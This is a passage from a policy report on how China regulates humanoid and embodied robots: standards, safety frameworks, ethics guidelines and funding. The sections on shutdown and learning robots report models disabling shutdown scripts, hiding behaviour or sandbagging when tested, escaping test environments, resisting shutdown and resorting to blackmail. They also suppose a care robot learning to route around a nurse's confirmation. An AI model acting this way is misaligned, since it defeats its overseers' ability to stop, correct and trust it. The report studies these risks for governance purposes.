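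Several requirements address the privacy problems that Li Zhi and Chen Yingying raised. Robots would have to protect private settings automatically, encrypt biometric data and delete data within a time limit. The data on a scrapped robot would have to be destroyed irreversibly. This would clear the robot's own memory but not the "algorithmic shadow" that worried Li and Chen.

These are still proposals to write standards. The first voluntary standards took about 18 months from approval to publication and almost two years to take effect. At that pace, mandatory standards would take effect around the end of 2028, although Yin says HEIS wants to speed up work on them. Companies could sell several generations of humanoids before then.

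### From an emergency stop to a testable clause

Chinese official texts share the principle that people should be able to stop a robot. The Ministry of Science and Technology's ethics guidelines of 30 November call for ways to intervene manually and transfer control, so that people can suspend, adjust or end an operation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). The safety part of the HEIS system includes emergency stops. To be enforceable, the principle also needs a numerical requirement and a test of whether a robot meets it.

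Technical standards are harder to write for a humanoid than for a factory arm. When someone cuts the power, an arm bolted to the floor can lock its joints, but a two-legged humanoid may fall on that person. The drafters have to decide whether "stop" means losing power, standing still or sitting down. For a robot plugging in connectors on a battery line, they would also have to decide whether it should withdraw the connector before stopping.

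To give an example with invented figures, a testable clause might require a robot walking at 0.5 metres a second with a 15-kilogram load to stop within half a second after a person presses the stop button, stay upright, and not move again until a person resets it. An inspector could check each requirement with a camera and a timer. Human takeover would need another clause on how quickly a remote operator gains control and what the robot does in the meantime.

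The figures E discussed with Beijing Daily include nothing of this kind. The table compares the emergency stop with the speed limit near people, which has progressed further.

| Step | Emergency stop | Walking speed near people |
|---|---|---|
| General plan | In the safety part of the HEIS system | Falls under the same part |
| Measurable requirement | None among the figures E gave | At most 0.5 metres a second, recommended from April 2027 |
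| Test method | No test announced | The national simulator standard offers a place to test it |
| Binding rule | None yet; the mechanical safety standard is a likely place | None yet |

证券时报's *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* (2026) reported in August that drafting had just started on a series of national methods for physically testing humanoid robots. Until those methods exist, two laboratories could test the same emergency stop differently and disagree about whether it works.

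### How many standards concern safety

The next table counts, by main purpose, the standards whose titles MIIT or the press had made public by early December. The planned ones include four that MIIT proposed in June, which cover work in electrical substations, work in appliance factories, after-sales service and connections between robot systems, according to 新华网's *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (2026).

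| | Safety, ethics or tracing responsibility | Interfaces, performance, testing, data or service |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2026 | 1 | 12 |
| Planned | 3 | 4 |

Safety is the main purpose of four of the 20 standards. If the other six mandatory standards proposed in December also concern humanoid safety, the share rises to ten of 26. Some standards in the right-hand column also contain safety requirements, such as the speed limit in the part on movement and the protective measures in the standard for training grounds. The table leaves out cybersecurity, which is largely the responsibility of TC260.

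The count understates how important safety is to the government. All three planned standards in the left-hand column would be mandatory, while the published standards on performance are voluntary. One mandatory clause on emergency stops would probably protect more people than a dozen voluntary standards that mention safety in passing. The difference partly reflects China's Standardization Law, which reserves mandatory standards for matters such as health, safety and security, but MIIT did not have to propose any for a product that few people own.

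### Protecting users and building an industry

People involved in the work often describe standards as a way to make robots cheaper and sell more of them. Robotics & Automation News reports that Liang Liang, the secretary-general of HEIS, said the February system would "reduce coordination and adaptation costs across the industrial chain". E compared a common interface to a standard screw hole, which lets a parts maker supply many companies without studying each one's robot. In Global Times's *加速技术迭代，筑牢安全底线* (2026), Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree and a vice-chair of HEIS, said robots could not do real work without industry standards. The government also wants enough capacity to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand.

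Yin's account of why companies adopt standards supports this reading. Yin told Yang that companies voluntarily follow a standard when it solves a problem they have, is practical and makes them more efficient. A common plug meets all three conditions, but a second emergency stop adds cost to every robot and may never prevent an accident that the manufacturer would have had to pay for. Yin therefore wants mandatory standards for product safety, the ethics of algorithms and privacy, where voluntary ones are least likely to work.

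In factories, measures that make robots safer often also help the industry grow. A representative of the robot maker UBTech told 郭 that safety is a precondition for using robots beside workers at scale. The planned substation standard is meant partly to help operators who are afraid to use humanoids at all. Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of AgiBot and another vice-chair of HEIS, regards the lack of standard touch sensors as a bottleneck for factory work. It can also be a safety problem, because a robot without a good sense of touch may not detect that it is crushing someone's hand.

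The two aims are more likely to conflict in homes. Unlike a factory, a family usually cannot test a robot before buying it or have engineers read the results. A company might also profit from a companion robot that a lonely customer cannot bear to switch off. The planned ban on encouraging emotional dependence would cost such a company sales, so it is better evidence of a wish to protect users than any published standard. Its effect will depend on whether the drafters can define dependence in a way inspectors can measure.

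## The national risk framework and the ethics guidelines

In the autumn of 2026 three Chinese state bodies published accounts of what can go wrong with robots that were broader than product standards, which deal with batteries, grips and walking speeds. TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, CESI published its report on the ethics of embodied AI on 13 October, and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for robot research on 30 November. The dangers they describe include lonely people growing attached to machines, fleets of robots failing together, and robots that learn faster than their supervisors can follow. All three bodies want people to stay in control, but none of the documents is binding, and there is still no agreed way to measure whether supervision is "effective".

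### Where robots stand in Framework 3.0

TC260 divides AI risks into three types. Endogenous risks are defects in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use or abuse the technology, and derivative risks are its effects on society, culture and ethics. TC260's meaning of "endogenous" differs from the others because it includes both biased datasets and faulty chips.

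The framework lists robots under application risks, between software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and cyberattacks. Its four entries on robots fill about half a page. The entries on perception and physical execution cover the spoofed sensors, sudden glare and faulty hardware that Chinese engineers usually discuss, while the other two cover risks beyond these.

For robots that live alongside people, keep them company or nurse them, the causes of harm TC260 lists include humanlike design that misleads people about what they are dealing with, the crossing of bodily boundaries, emotional dependence and manipulation, unclear responsibility, and missing ethical rules. TC260 counts the last two as dangers because the victim of an accident may have no basis for holding anyone to account. Most lists of technical risks would leave them out as legal matters.

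The fourth entry covers groups of robots in warehouses, on production lines, in unmanned swarms and on roads where vehicles exchange data with roadside equipment. One robot may go out of control, the robots' communication protocol may be flawed, or the group may behave in a way nobody designed. Suppose 200 warehouse robots share a map and one wrongly reports a blocked aisle, so the others turn into the next aisle, where people are working. Each robot has followed its instructions, so testing any one of them would reveal no fault. China's first national standards for humanoids give performance figures only for single robots.

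Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the separate headings for agents and robots in an interview in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said that regulators used to deal mainly with things that people carried from the physical world onto the internet, but that what software does online can now also affect the physical world, such as streets and factories.

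### What changed between the versions

TC260 issued version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), it was meant to implement the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus on AI safety. Wen described it as focused on endogenous and application risks. Version 2.0, issued a year later, covered derivative risks, such as effects on jobs, more fully and included principles for trustworthy AI. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* names the finer classification of risks and the new grading principles as the main changes.

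Version 3.0 is mostly a response to agents. According to Wen, large models moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks in late 2025. The Chinese text has a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents and no equivalent for robots, so the new heading does not mean that robots had become TC260's main concern.

Much of the material on agents also applies to robots. TC260 warns of agents with excessive permissions, hijacked goals, tampered tools and corrupted memories. A household robot that can open the front door through an app has such a permission. If someone plants a false memory that a stranger is a family friend, the robot may let the stranger in even if its cameras and motors work properly.

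The frameworks also tend to become standards. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0, and that rules on labelling AI-generated content were in force by the following autumn. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. The half-page on robots could therefore lead to a more demanding standard, although TC260 would have to agree with MIIT's committees on who writes it.

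### Models that refuse to shut down

Under its principle of preventing loss of control, TC260 names runaway agents as a prominent risk and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to deal with it.

A box in the chapter on model defects gives the evidence. Some models that were told to shut down carried on with their task by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and hid what they had done or deliberately performed worse. Some broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and makes safety tests less reliable.

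TC260's four entries on robots cover machines that break, get hacked or upset people, but none covers a robot that disobeys, for example by refusing to shut down. In these entries, "loss of control" means a single machine going wrong within a group. But a robot maker can use the same kind of model that disabled the shutdown script. A button that cuts the power would still stop such a robot, but a spoken "stop" or a network command might not.

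The framework also contains some of the strongest language about extreme risks in any Chinese technical document on AI. Its preface says that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether this will exceed their foresight and control. TC260 includes threats to human survival among the dangers that need prompt action, and wants research towards agreed rules on catastrophic risks. In the same chapter it calls innovation the first priority and recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under supervision and make mistakes without the usual consequences. An official who wanted to delay a risky robot and the company that wanted to launch it could both quote this chapter.

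### Who is supposed to do what

TC260 pairs its risk families with technical countermeasures. It also adds management measures and separate guidelines for people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI. China Central Television reports that the technical countermeasures include safety testing and the ability to trace what a system has done. Under the management measures, companies need internal rules and emergency procedures so that they can detect, locate and deal with problems.

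Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which worked on the framework, told the broadcaster that testing should have three layers: a company assesses its own system, an outside body verifies the result, and regulators check a sample. The tests should change with the technology and the setting. Matching tests to the setting is sensible for robots, because a humanoid that is safe on a factory floor may not be safe on a hospital stairway.

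Wang Zhiwei, of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed routine professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. The Fudan-led survey also found little research on defences against backdoors in robot control models.

According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. On a robot fleet, this might be a single command that stops every machine, which would be valuable if a bad update made all the robots dangerous at once. The command would also be an attractive target for attackers, who could use it to stop a hospital's robots while some were carrying patients.

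TC260 gives companies the main responsibility for safety, from a product's design to its withdrawal. The government writes rules and monitors, while industry associations share news of incidents. This works well when one company makes the whole product, but few robots are made that way. The law firm Han Kun describes a typical machine as the joint work of a manufacturer, a model company, a cloud provider and suppliers of chips and sensors, with dealers and integrators installing it on the customer's premises. Any of these companies, or the customer, can undo the others' safety work, for instance when the model company sends an update or the customer changes the settings.

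Han Kun therefore recommends finding out who actually holds each kind of control: who decides what the robot may do, who can update or stop it remotely, and who has the records needed to reconstruct an accident. This is a better guide to responsibility than the framework's general duty on companies, because a manufacturer can hardly be held responsible for a remote stop that only its cloud provider can operate.

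### Grading a care robot

CESI's report sorts the ethical risks of embodied AI into six areas and five levels, from R1 to R5. People.cn's German-language account, *China veröffentlicht Bericht über ethische Governance für verkörperte KI* (2026), lists the areas. The table applies these areas to a hypothetical robot that lifts an 85-year-old woman out of bed, reminds her to take her medicine and talks to her in the evenings.

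| Risk area | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Harm to people's autonomy, relationships and right to develop | She stops ringing her friends because the robot is always there |
| Injury and danger to the public | The robot drops her |
| Invasion of privacy and misuse of data | It records her while she is undressing |
| Bias, discrimination and exclusion from services | It cannot understand her dialect |
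| Mistaken identity and overestimated abilities | She trusts it to notice a stroke, which it cannot do |
| Unclear responsibility when an incident is hard to trace | She breaks a hip, and nobody can establish why |

The level depends on how severe the possible consequences are. If R5 is the most severe level and the worst consequence decides the grade, this robot belongs in R5, because a fall can kill a frail person. If the worst it could do were to misunderstand her dialect, it would be near the bottom of the scale. People.cn gives no dividing lines between the levels, so someone who thinks a broken hip is the worst realistic outcome could argue for R4.

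Because the framework grades risk by severity alone, a second brake would not move the robot out of R5. A fall would be much less likely but could still kill. The manufacturer could lower the grade only by limiting the harm the robot can do, for example by removing the lifting function. This may be deliberate, since Zhang Shizong, deputy head of CESI's IT research centre, named limits on a machine's functions as the first of three layers of protection. The others are control over the data it collects, and a clear label and an off switch so that users keep their freedom of choice.

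TC260 would grade the same robot differently, because its three factors are the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. Ten such robots in a trial would get a lower risk grade than ten thousand in ordinary homes, although each could do the same harm to its owner. TC260's method suits a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, but CESI's is more useful to a family that wants to know how dangerous its own robot is.

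Zhang said that China would speed up work on national standards, including guidelines on ethical governance for embodied AI. The drafters will need to reconcile the two scales, or a company may get a high grade from one committee and a low one from another. CESI is well placed to help because it also hosts TC260's secretariat.

### The science ministry's five principles

The ministry's guidelines come from the AI subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. They cover research and development, so they apply to a robot before any product standard does. Li Tao of Nankai University discussed the five principles for Science and Technology Daily.

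| Principle | What it means, according to Li |
|---|---|
| People first, greater well-being | If efficiency conflicts with a person's safety, safety comes first |
| Safety, controllability and human oversight | People can intervene where necessary and have final control |
| Privacy and minimum necessary data | A robot that constantly senses its surroundings collects only what its functions need |
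| Fairness and inclusion | Differences in cost and ability should not deepen existing inequality |
| Responsibility and traceability | People are ultimately responsible, and developers keep records throughout |

Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, told the newspaper that robots need their own rules because "the physical world does not forgive mistakes." Developers, Gong said, are now giving decision-making power to machines whose physical actions can be irreversible. An engineer may be able to roll back a software system after an algorithm misjudges something, but a robot that makes the same misjudgement may act on it in a way that nobody can undo.

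Gong is right that a robot has no general undo function, though the contrast is a little too sharp. Nobody can recall a leaked medical file, and a robot that picks up the wrong cup can put it down again. Because a mistake may be impossible to correct, people have to do more of the checking before the robot acts. The care robot could hand over a book without asking anyone, for example, but it should wait for a nurse before giving a double dose of heart medicine.

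The guidelines require a prominent mark that identifies the machine as a robot. According to Xinhua, robots must not hide that they are machines or imitate people in ways that could mislead. Gao Xuesong, a researcher at a computing laboratory in Tianjin, argued that people can decide how to treat a robot only once they know it is one. The mark hardly matters on a metal humanoid, but it will matter more as robots acquire soft skin and natural voices, especially for people with failing sight or memory.

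Under the guidelines, a robot must always remain under effective human supervision and authorisation, and people must be able to end what it is doing, 新华网 reports. Developers must also let a person take over, pause the robot or adjust its action. Being able to stop the robot is not always enough. If something goes wrong while the care robot is holding the woman in the air, pausing it leaves her hanging and cutting the power may drop her, so the carer needs to take over and lower her gently.

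### Limits on emotional dependence

The guidelines require robots for children, old people and people with disabilities to have a special risk assessment and a design that protects users from excessive dependence and emotional manipulation. If a robot is meant to keep someone company for a long time, its developers must assess how attached the user may become and how hard it would be for the user to leave. They must also build in a way to end the relationship.

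One unusually concrete requirement is that developers may not optimise a robot for longer use or stronger attachment. An ethics committee could check this by reading the training objective and the targets the company sets for its product team. A company could still train its robot to increase subscription renewals, which would encourage much the same behaviour, so the committee would also need to ask what the chosen target rewards in practice.

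A binding regulation on human-like AI services already covers some of these issues. The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued it on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, in the Beijing organisation Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the regulation applies to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts everyday tools such as tutoring programs. It also bars providers from offering virtual partners or family members to minors and requires a parent's consent for users under 14.

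The rule applies based on what a service does, so it would probably cover a robot that acts as a child's virtual sister but not a warehouse robot that says good morning. However, the regulators wrote it with chatbots in mind. A ban on virtual relatives does not settle whether a robot may hug a child, which is the kind of bodily boundary that TC260 worries about.

The rule's December 2025 draft required a person to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user spoke of suicide. The final version instead requires the provider to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. In Concordia's reading, the agencies removed duties that companies would have found difficult to carry out at scale. Robot makers could raise the same objection if a ministry tried to make the new guidelines' switch to human control binding, because someone would have to be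 on call for every robot.

### Robots that keep learning

The guidelines set special requirements for robots that continue to learn and adapt after they are built. Developers must pay attention to how this learning affects supervision, and keep the robot's behaviour within what people can monitor and correct. They must also define which decisions the robot may make alone, which a human supervisor must make, and when the robot must wait for a person to confirm.

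If the care robot must ask a nurse before each lift but is trained to finish its morning round quickly, waiting for the nurse slows it down. It might learn that helping the woman slide to the edge of the bed does not count as a lift and so needs no confirmation. This would break no rule, but the nurse would no longer supervise the most dangerous part of the morning. English-speaking researchers discuss the general problem of keeping a learning system open to correction as "corrigibility".

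Developers must repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update, a new function, an increase in autonomy or a change of setting. The ethics committee reviews the project again if necessary, and the developers keep records of the process. This is one of the guidelines' most useful requirements, because a review of the original robot reveals little about a later version with a different model.

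The standard of a "major" change fits new versions better than gradual learning. A robot that changes slightly every night may never undergo a "major" change, yet after six months it may behave quite differently from the one the committee approved. Developers could give the robot the same tasks every month and start a new assessment when the results have moved by more than an agreed amount. They could also switch off learning for dangerous actions such as lifting.

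### How urgent loss of control is

Issue 24 of AI Safety in China says that CAICT, a major state-affiliated think tank, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in a 58-page report on AI safety released on 24 November 2025. This seems to conflict with TC260's warnings.

Concordia's more detailed account supports its headline, but the "medium-low" rating applies to loss of control and self-awareness in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. It doesn't cover a robot arm that fails to stop. CAICT sets priorities by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. For the general intelligence risks, it rated the severity as very high but the near-term likelihood and the maturity as low, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. CAICT gives risks that have not yet reached physical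 space as an example of what might deserve low priority, which implies a higher priority for robots.

A second CAICT report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Research Report"), is easy to confuse with the first. Its title includes the year 2025, but it appeared in January 2026 and covers events from December 2025, so it cannot be the one that Concordia summarised. It aims to give companies a practical scheme that combines management and technology during development, deployment and use. It mentions robots only in passing, remarking that embodied AI is giving them higher cognition and the ability to learn by themselves.

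In this report, CAICT treats disobedience by models as a serious risk. It cites experiments by the American group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, even after an explicit instruction to allow it, and tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs when it faced being switched off. CAICT recommends testing for such behaviour, for instance by disguising a test as ordinary work. Its own measurements of hallucination may matter more to robot makers at present. CAICT found that language models hallucinated in more than 10 per cent of their outputs, and models that also handle images in more than 30 per cent. Robots that plan from camera pictures depend on these image-handling models.

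The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, used much more alarming language a year after CAICT's ranking. Its November 2026 essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might endanger humanity's survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who had analysed version 2.0 of the framework, considered it the strongest statement on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

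CAICT and Qiushi disagree less than they appear to, since both regard the possible harm as enormous. CAICT gave the risk a lower priority because it judged the danger neither likely soon nor technically mature. In the months between the two publications, TC260 recorded models that had broken out of their test environments and into real systems. Such evidence should raise the priority under CAICT's own method.

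The essay also matters because it appeared in Qiushi, which is much closer to the leadership than an expert committee is. In late 2025 an expert report for the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises, had warned of risks to human survival, but the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. Concordia concluded that experts were driving the discussion and that top leaders were not. An essay in Qiushi is still not a decision by the leadership, and this one was about advanced models in general, so it is weak evidence that anyone in the Party expects the threat to come from robots.

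### What is binding, and on whom

Most of what these bodies have written about robots is advice, but the table includes two binding rules from April 2026 that provide a way to put some of it into practice.

| Document | Force | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Companies; regulators may measure them against it |
| CESI's ethics report | None; may feed into national standards | Nobody is obliged to |
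| Science ministry's ethics guidelines | Guidance | Developers and ethics committees |
| AI ethics review measures | Binding | Ethics committees, under rules from MIIT and nine other bodies |
| Regulation on human-like AI services | Binding | The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies |

Wen told China Central Television that regulators can use Framework 3.0 to assess companies, and that companies that follow it can expect more trust from customers. Regulatory scrutiny is probably the stronger incentive. A robot maker that had ignored a published warning about sensor spoofing would find it hard to convince an investigator that a resulting accident was unforeseeable.

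The ethics review measures have more bearing on the ministry's guidelines. They require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they begin. Certain high-risk projects need a further expert review. A committee judging a companion robot will naturally consult the ministry's guidelines, so a developer may have to answer questions based on them even though they are formally only advice.

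The committee's weakness is that it may belong to the company it is reviewing. An organisation can instead send the review to an outside service centre, and the measures forbid the same centre from conducting both the first review and the expert review of a project. Gong wants developers to disclose their interests and committees to monitor projects after approving them. Neither proposal would do much to protect an employee on the committee who votes against the company's most important product.

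A national AI law could settle more of this, but China is not close to passing one. Concordia noted two articles in state media in April 2026 that argued against a unified law for now, one on the ground that conditions were not ripe.

### What "effective" supervision would need

Li Tao offered the most helpful definition of supervision so far, describing it as a real ability to understand, judge and intervene rather than a slogan. Each part of that definition raises a question that the guidelines' principles do not answer.

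Understanding a robot's decisions is difficult because current algorithms reason opaquely, a defect that TC260 itself lists. A supervisor may see that a robot is reaching for a bottle without knowing why. Developers could settle for having the robot display its next action and target, so that a supervising nurse would at least know which bottle it had chosen.

People need time to judge whether to approve a robot's action. Suppose one night nurse supervises 20 care robots, and each requests confirmation six times an hour. That is 120 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds, on top of the nurse's other work. The nurse would soon be approving them without looking, but the home could still show records that every robot had its human confirmation points. A meaningful rule would need to limit the number of robots or requests per person, based on how dangerous the actions were.

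A person's ability to intervene depends on distance and speed as well as authority. A carer in the same room can catch a falling patient, but a remote operator 500 kilometres away can only send a command, which won't arrive if the connection drops. If the robot moves faster than the operator can react, its own safety system has final control in practice, even though the rules give it to the operator. Drafters could test for this by creating a fault at a random moment and checking whether the person on duty, while watching the usual number of robots, prevents the injury.

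## Public funding and industrial plans

China's national and local governments support robots mainly to build an industry. Their plans set targets for companies, products, parts and numbers of machines. The plans mention safety mostly as a feature to engineer or a test to pass, and they specify no amount of funding for it.

### Why robots became a national priority

Hannas and colleagues note that Premier Li Qiang's annual government work report included embodied AI for the first time on 5 March 2025. The report listed it as an industry of the future, along with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G. That October, the Communist Party's Central Committee recommended embodied AI as a new source of growth, and MERICS reports that it is a priority in the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030).

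In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Embodied AI: China's Big Bet on Smart Robots*, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) attribute the timing of China's embodied AI policy to the state of its economy. Xi Jinping has long wanted digital technology to serve the "real economy" of goods and essential services. They argue that when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Party probably concluded that Chinese AI was ready to move into that economy, which was suffering from a property crisis, weak consumption and the start of population decline. The release may have sped up the policy, which was already under way. Beijing's city government had named embodied AI as a research path in May 2023, and MIIT issued guidelines on humanoids that November.

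Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer identify five goals: economic growth, help with an ageing population, military strength, influence through exports, and artificial general intelligence. The military goal fits badly with the civilian principle of human control, because a robot designed to keep going without its operator would be hard for a person to take over. *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, has described future machines that would adapt to the battlefield on their own instead of only carrying out orders, making them harder to disable by electronic interference.

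### A body as a route to general intelligence

Many Chinese scientists also think that AI needs a body to reach general intelligence. In Hannas and colleagues' account of the argument, language models learn from descriptions of the world, while a robot that pushes a cup can observe directly whether the cup slides or falls over. The robot can gather experience that nobody has written down, and a network of robots can share what each one learns. Lu Cewu and Wang He call the lack of physical interaction a bottleneck to general intelligence. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences goes further and calls embodied intelligence the only way for AI to keep developing.

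Hannas and colleagues take seriously the idea that embodiment could lead to general intelligence, but they accept that a body will not produce it by itself. The embodied route is also not fully separate from the language-model route, because most embodied systems use a language model for much of their reasoning.

If general intelligence did arrive through robots, concerns about very advanced AI would belong in robot policy. A 2024 grading guide from China's National Library of Standards makes general intelligence the highest grade of embodied AI. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's three-year plan, *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, opens by calling embodied AI an important technical path to general AI. But the commission's drafting note lists the main problems as unsettled algorithms, expensive hardware and the difficulty of commercialisation, and none of the plan's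 five headings mentions safety. The officials seem to have adopted the scientists' hopes for general intelligence without connecting them to the dangers.

### The money announced so far

The largest sums cover much more than robots. MERICS reports the national figure in the table, and Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer report the two city funds. The smaller amounts come from *闵行区推进具身智能产业创新发展的若干政策措施* (2026), a set of support measures from Shanghai's Minhang District, and *机器人创新产品首试首用奖励申报说明*, Beijing's guide to applying for awards for the first use of a new robot.

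| Source of money | Announced amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Venture Capital Guidance Fund and three regional funds | 1 trillion yuan over 20 years | Robotics and other emerging technologies |
| Beijing investment fund | 100 billion yuan over 15 years | AI and robotics |
| Shanghai embodied AI fund | 560 million yuan at its first closing | Embodied AI |
| Minhang, parts | 30% of a project's research costs, up to 30 million yuan | Motors, sensors, joints and chips |
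| Minhang, computing | 30% of costs, up to 5 million yuan a year | Buying or renting computing power |
| Beijing first-use awards | Up to 500,000 yuan a product and 2 million a company each year | First use of a new robot in a typical setting |

These figures are announcements and upper limits, not actual spending. Spread evenly, Beijing's fund comes to less than 7 billion yuan a year for all of AI and robotics. The city's target of 100 billion yuan for the size of its embodied AI industry is separate from the fund. A "closing" means investors have committed money to a fund, which may take years to invest it.

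The small local schemes reveal more than the trillion-yuan fund because they specify what a company must do to get paid. In Minhang, a company qualifies for the parts subsidy once it owns the intellectual property and has put the product on sale. In Beijing, a company needs a test report from an accredited laboratory that covers the performance figures in the city's product catalogue. Officials could use that catalogue to improve safety at little cost, for instance by requiring a tested emergency stop for any robot that receives an award.

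### Ten thousand robots by the end of 2026

In June 2026 MIIT and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees the central state-owned companies, launched a programme to deploy humanoid robots. They want the robots used regularly in a range of representative settings and more than 100 valuable applications by the end of the year.

The programme's best-known target is 10,000 robots, but English accounts make it sound firmer than it is. *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence* (Tang, 2026) describes the "commercial rollout" of 10,000 humanoids. The Chinese wording, in 新华网's *实景实训行动启动 人形机器人加速开启“作业模式”* (2026), is closer to building the *capacity* to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand. Similarly, Hannas and colleagues describe the goal of Beijing's three-year plan as deploying some 10,000 robots, while the Chinese text refers to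 mass production passing 10,000, which does not require the robots to be put to work.

Ten provinces and cities must each choose at least 20 workplaces as training sites, and each participating state company must choose at least ten, according to *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*, an English summary of the notice. The sample battery-testing project in the official planning form deploys ten robots. If all 200 provincial and city sites did the same, they would deploy 2,000 robots. Reaching 10,000 would therefore depend on the state companies, larger sites or rapid copying of successful projects. MIIT's slogan for this copying is to validate one, deploy a batch and bring along a whole field.

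Ten thousand is also a small part of Chinese production. Zhang Jiaqi (2026) reports in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* that, according to an MIIT official, production had passed 40,000 by the end of June. By August, only a little over 28,000 humanoids had identity numbers. Unless the two figures cover different machines, more than a quarter of these robots were outside the tracing system.

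新华网's account of the notice gives no central budget. Provinces and state companies are to pay through special funds and awards, and MIIT will favour the successful ones in later policies, standards and projects. In its application form for the programme, Shanghai asks each applicant for an investment estimate and its sources of funding, so officials may eventually know the total cost even if it is not published.

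The programme calls for users or outside bodies to test robots for safety and reliability, as well as success rates, efficiency and economic viability. Developers are to improve collision detection, force limits and emergency braking, and to fit robots with "black boxes" that record what happened. Local governments may also try out robot insurance.

The planning form includes less about safety. It has columns for the application, technical requirements, partners and the number of robots to deploy by November, but none for injuries, near misses or emergency stops. Applicants could add a safety target under technical requirements, but the battery-testing sample doesn't include one.

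Plans were due on 30 June and final reports on 30 November. Shao Hao, who runs the phone maker Vivo's robotics laboratory, told Karen Tian (2026), in *From dance to factory floor*, that six months was not long but that a concentrated effort could help the industry settle on workable designs sooner. That may be true of grasping and walking, but five months is too short to learn how often joints fail after two years of wear.

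### Training grounds and the need for data

The programme is partly meant to improve the robots. MIIT's explanation in 中国电子报 (2026) describes a loop in which robots train, work, and improve through use. MIIT acknowledges that models, bodies and data still have shortcomings, and says that real workplaces are the way to overcome them.

The amount of data needed helps explain the hurry. CAICT's *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026) ("Research Report on Embodied AI Training Grounds") cites an estimate of how many robots it would take to produce the roughly 10 million hours of data that a general robot model may need. The estimate assumes that each robot produces two useful hours of data a day for 300 working days, or 600 hours a year, so 10,000 robots would produce 6 million hours a year. That is several times the world's current stock of good-quality data. Meeting a deployment target therefore also supplies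 training data, and the people working beside the robots help to train them.

Training grounds let robots make many of their early mistakes away from customers. A typical ground copies parts of a factory, shop or home. Operators control robots remotely, or do the task themselves while wearing cameras and sensor gloves. Staff then clean and label the recordings. CAICT found that 86 per cent of the grounds with published details include manufacturing, and about a quarter include emergency work such as rescue or mine inspection.

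A large robot training ground costs tens of millions of yuan to build, and sometimes more than 100 million. The robots are the biggest expense. Local governments often supply land, money or policy support, and robot companies have built other grounds for their own use. Most grounds are less than a year old and have no proven way to make a profit. CAICT calculates that a ground costing 50 million yuan and producing 100,000 hours of data a year would need more than three years to recover its costs, even if it sold all the data.

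The grounds' main safety advantage is that staff can repeat a failure on purpose. They can change the lighting, move an object or have a person get in the way, then retrain the robot and try again. A factory could hardly allow this on a working production line. CAICT also reports growing interest in recordings of failures, human takeovers and recoveries, which many grounds used to throw away.

Safety testing need not be expensive by the industry's standards. CAICT cites figures that put the cost of data from remotely operated robots at about 275 yuan an hour at scale. At that rate, a thousand hours of data on interruptions, falls and people stepping into the robot's path would cost 275,000 yuan. Even if safety tests cost ten times as much, they would cost far less than a large training ground.

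Many training grounds collect data on the same easy tasks, such as folding clothes and tidying tables in home settings. Some sell their data without training a robot on it, so they never find out whether it leads to safe behaviour. CAICT lists safety and compliance among six areas that need standards, and wants those standards to settle who is responsible at each stage. A planned industry standard would give grounds up to five stars, based partly on risk control. CAICT wrote the report with a humanoid robot company, and robot makers that own training grounds contributed, so the report's criticisms of the grounds are more persuasive than its optimism.

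### Chinese parts and foreign chips

Much of the industrial policy is about replacing foreign technology. MIIT's *人形机器人创新发展指导意见* (2023), its guidelines on humanoids, uses *anquan* to describe supply, with the goal of a "secure and effective" supply of core parts by 2025 and a "secure and reliable" supply chain by 2027. The danger, as in the Xiuhu appeal for domestic technology, is losing access to a supplier.

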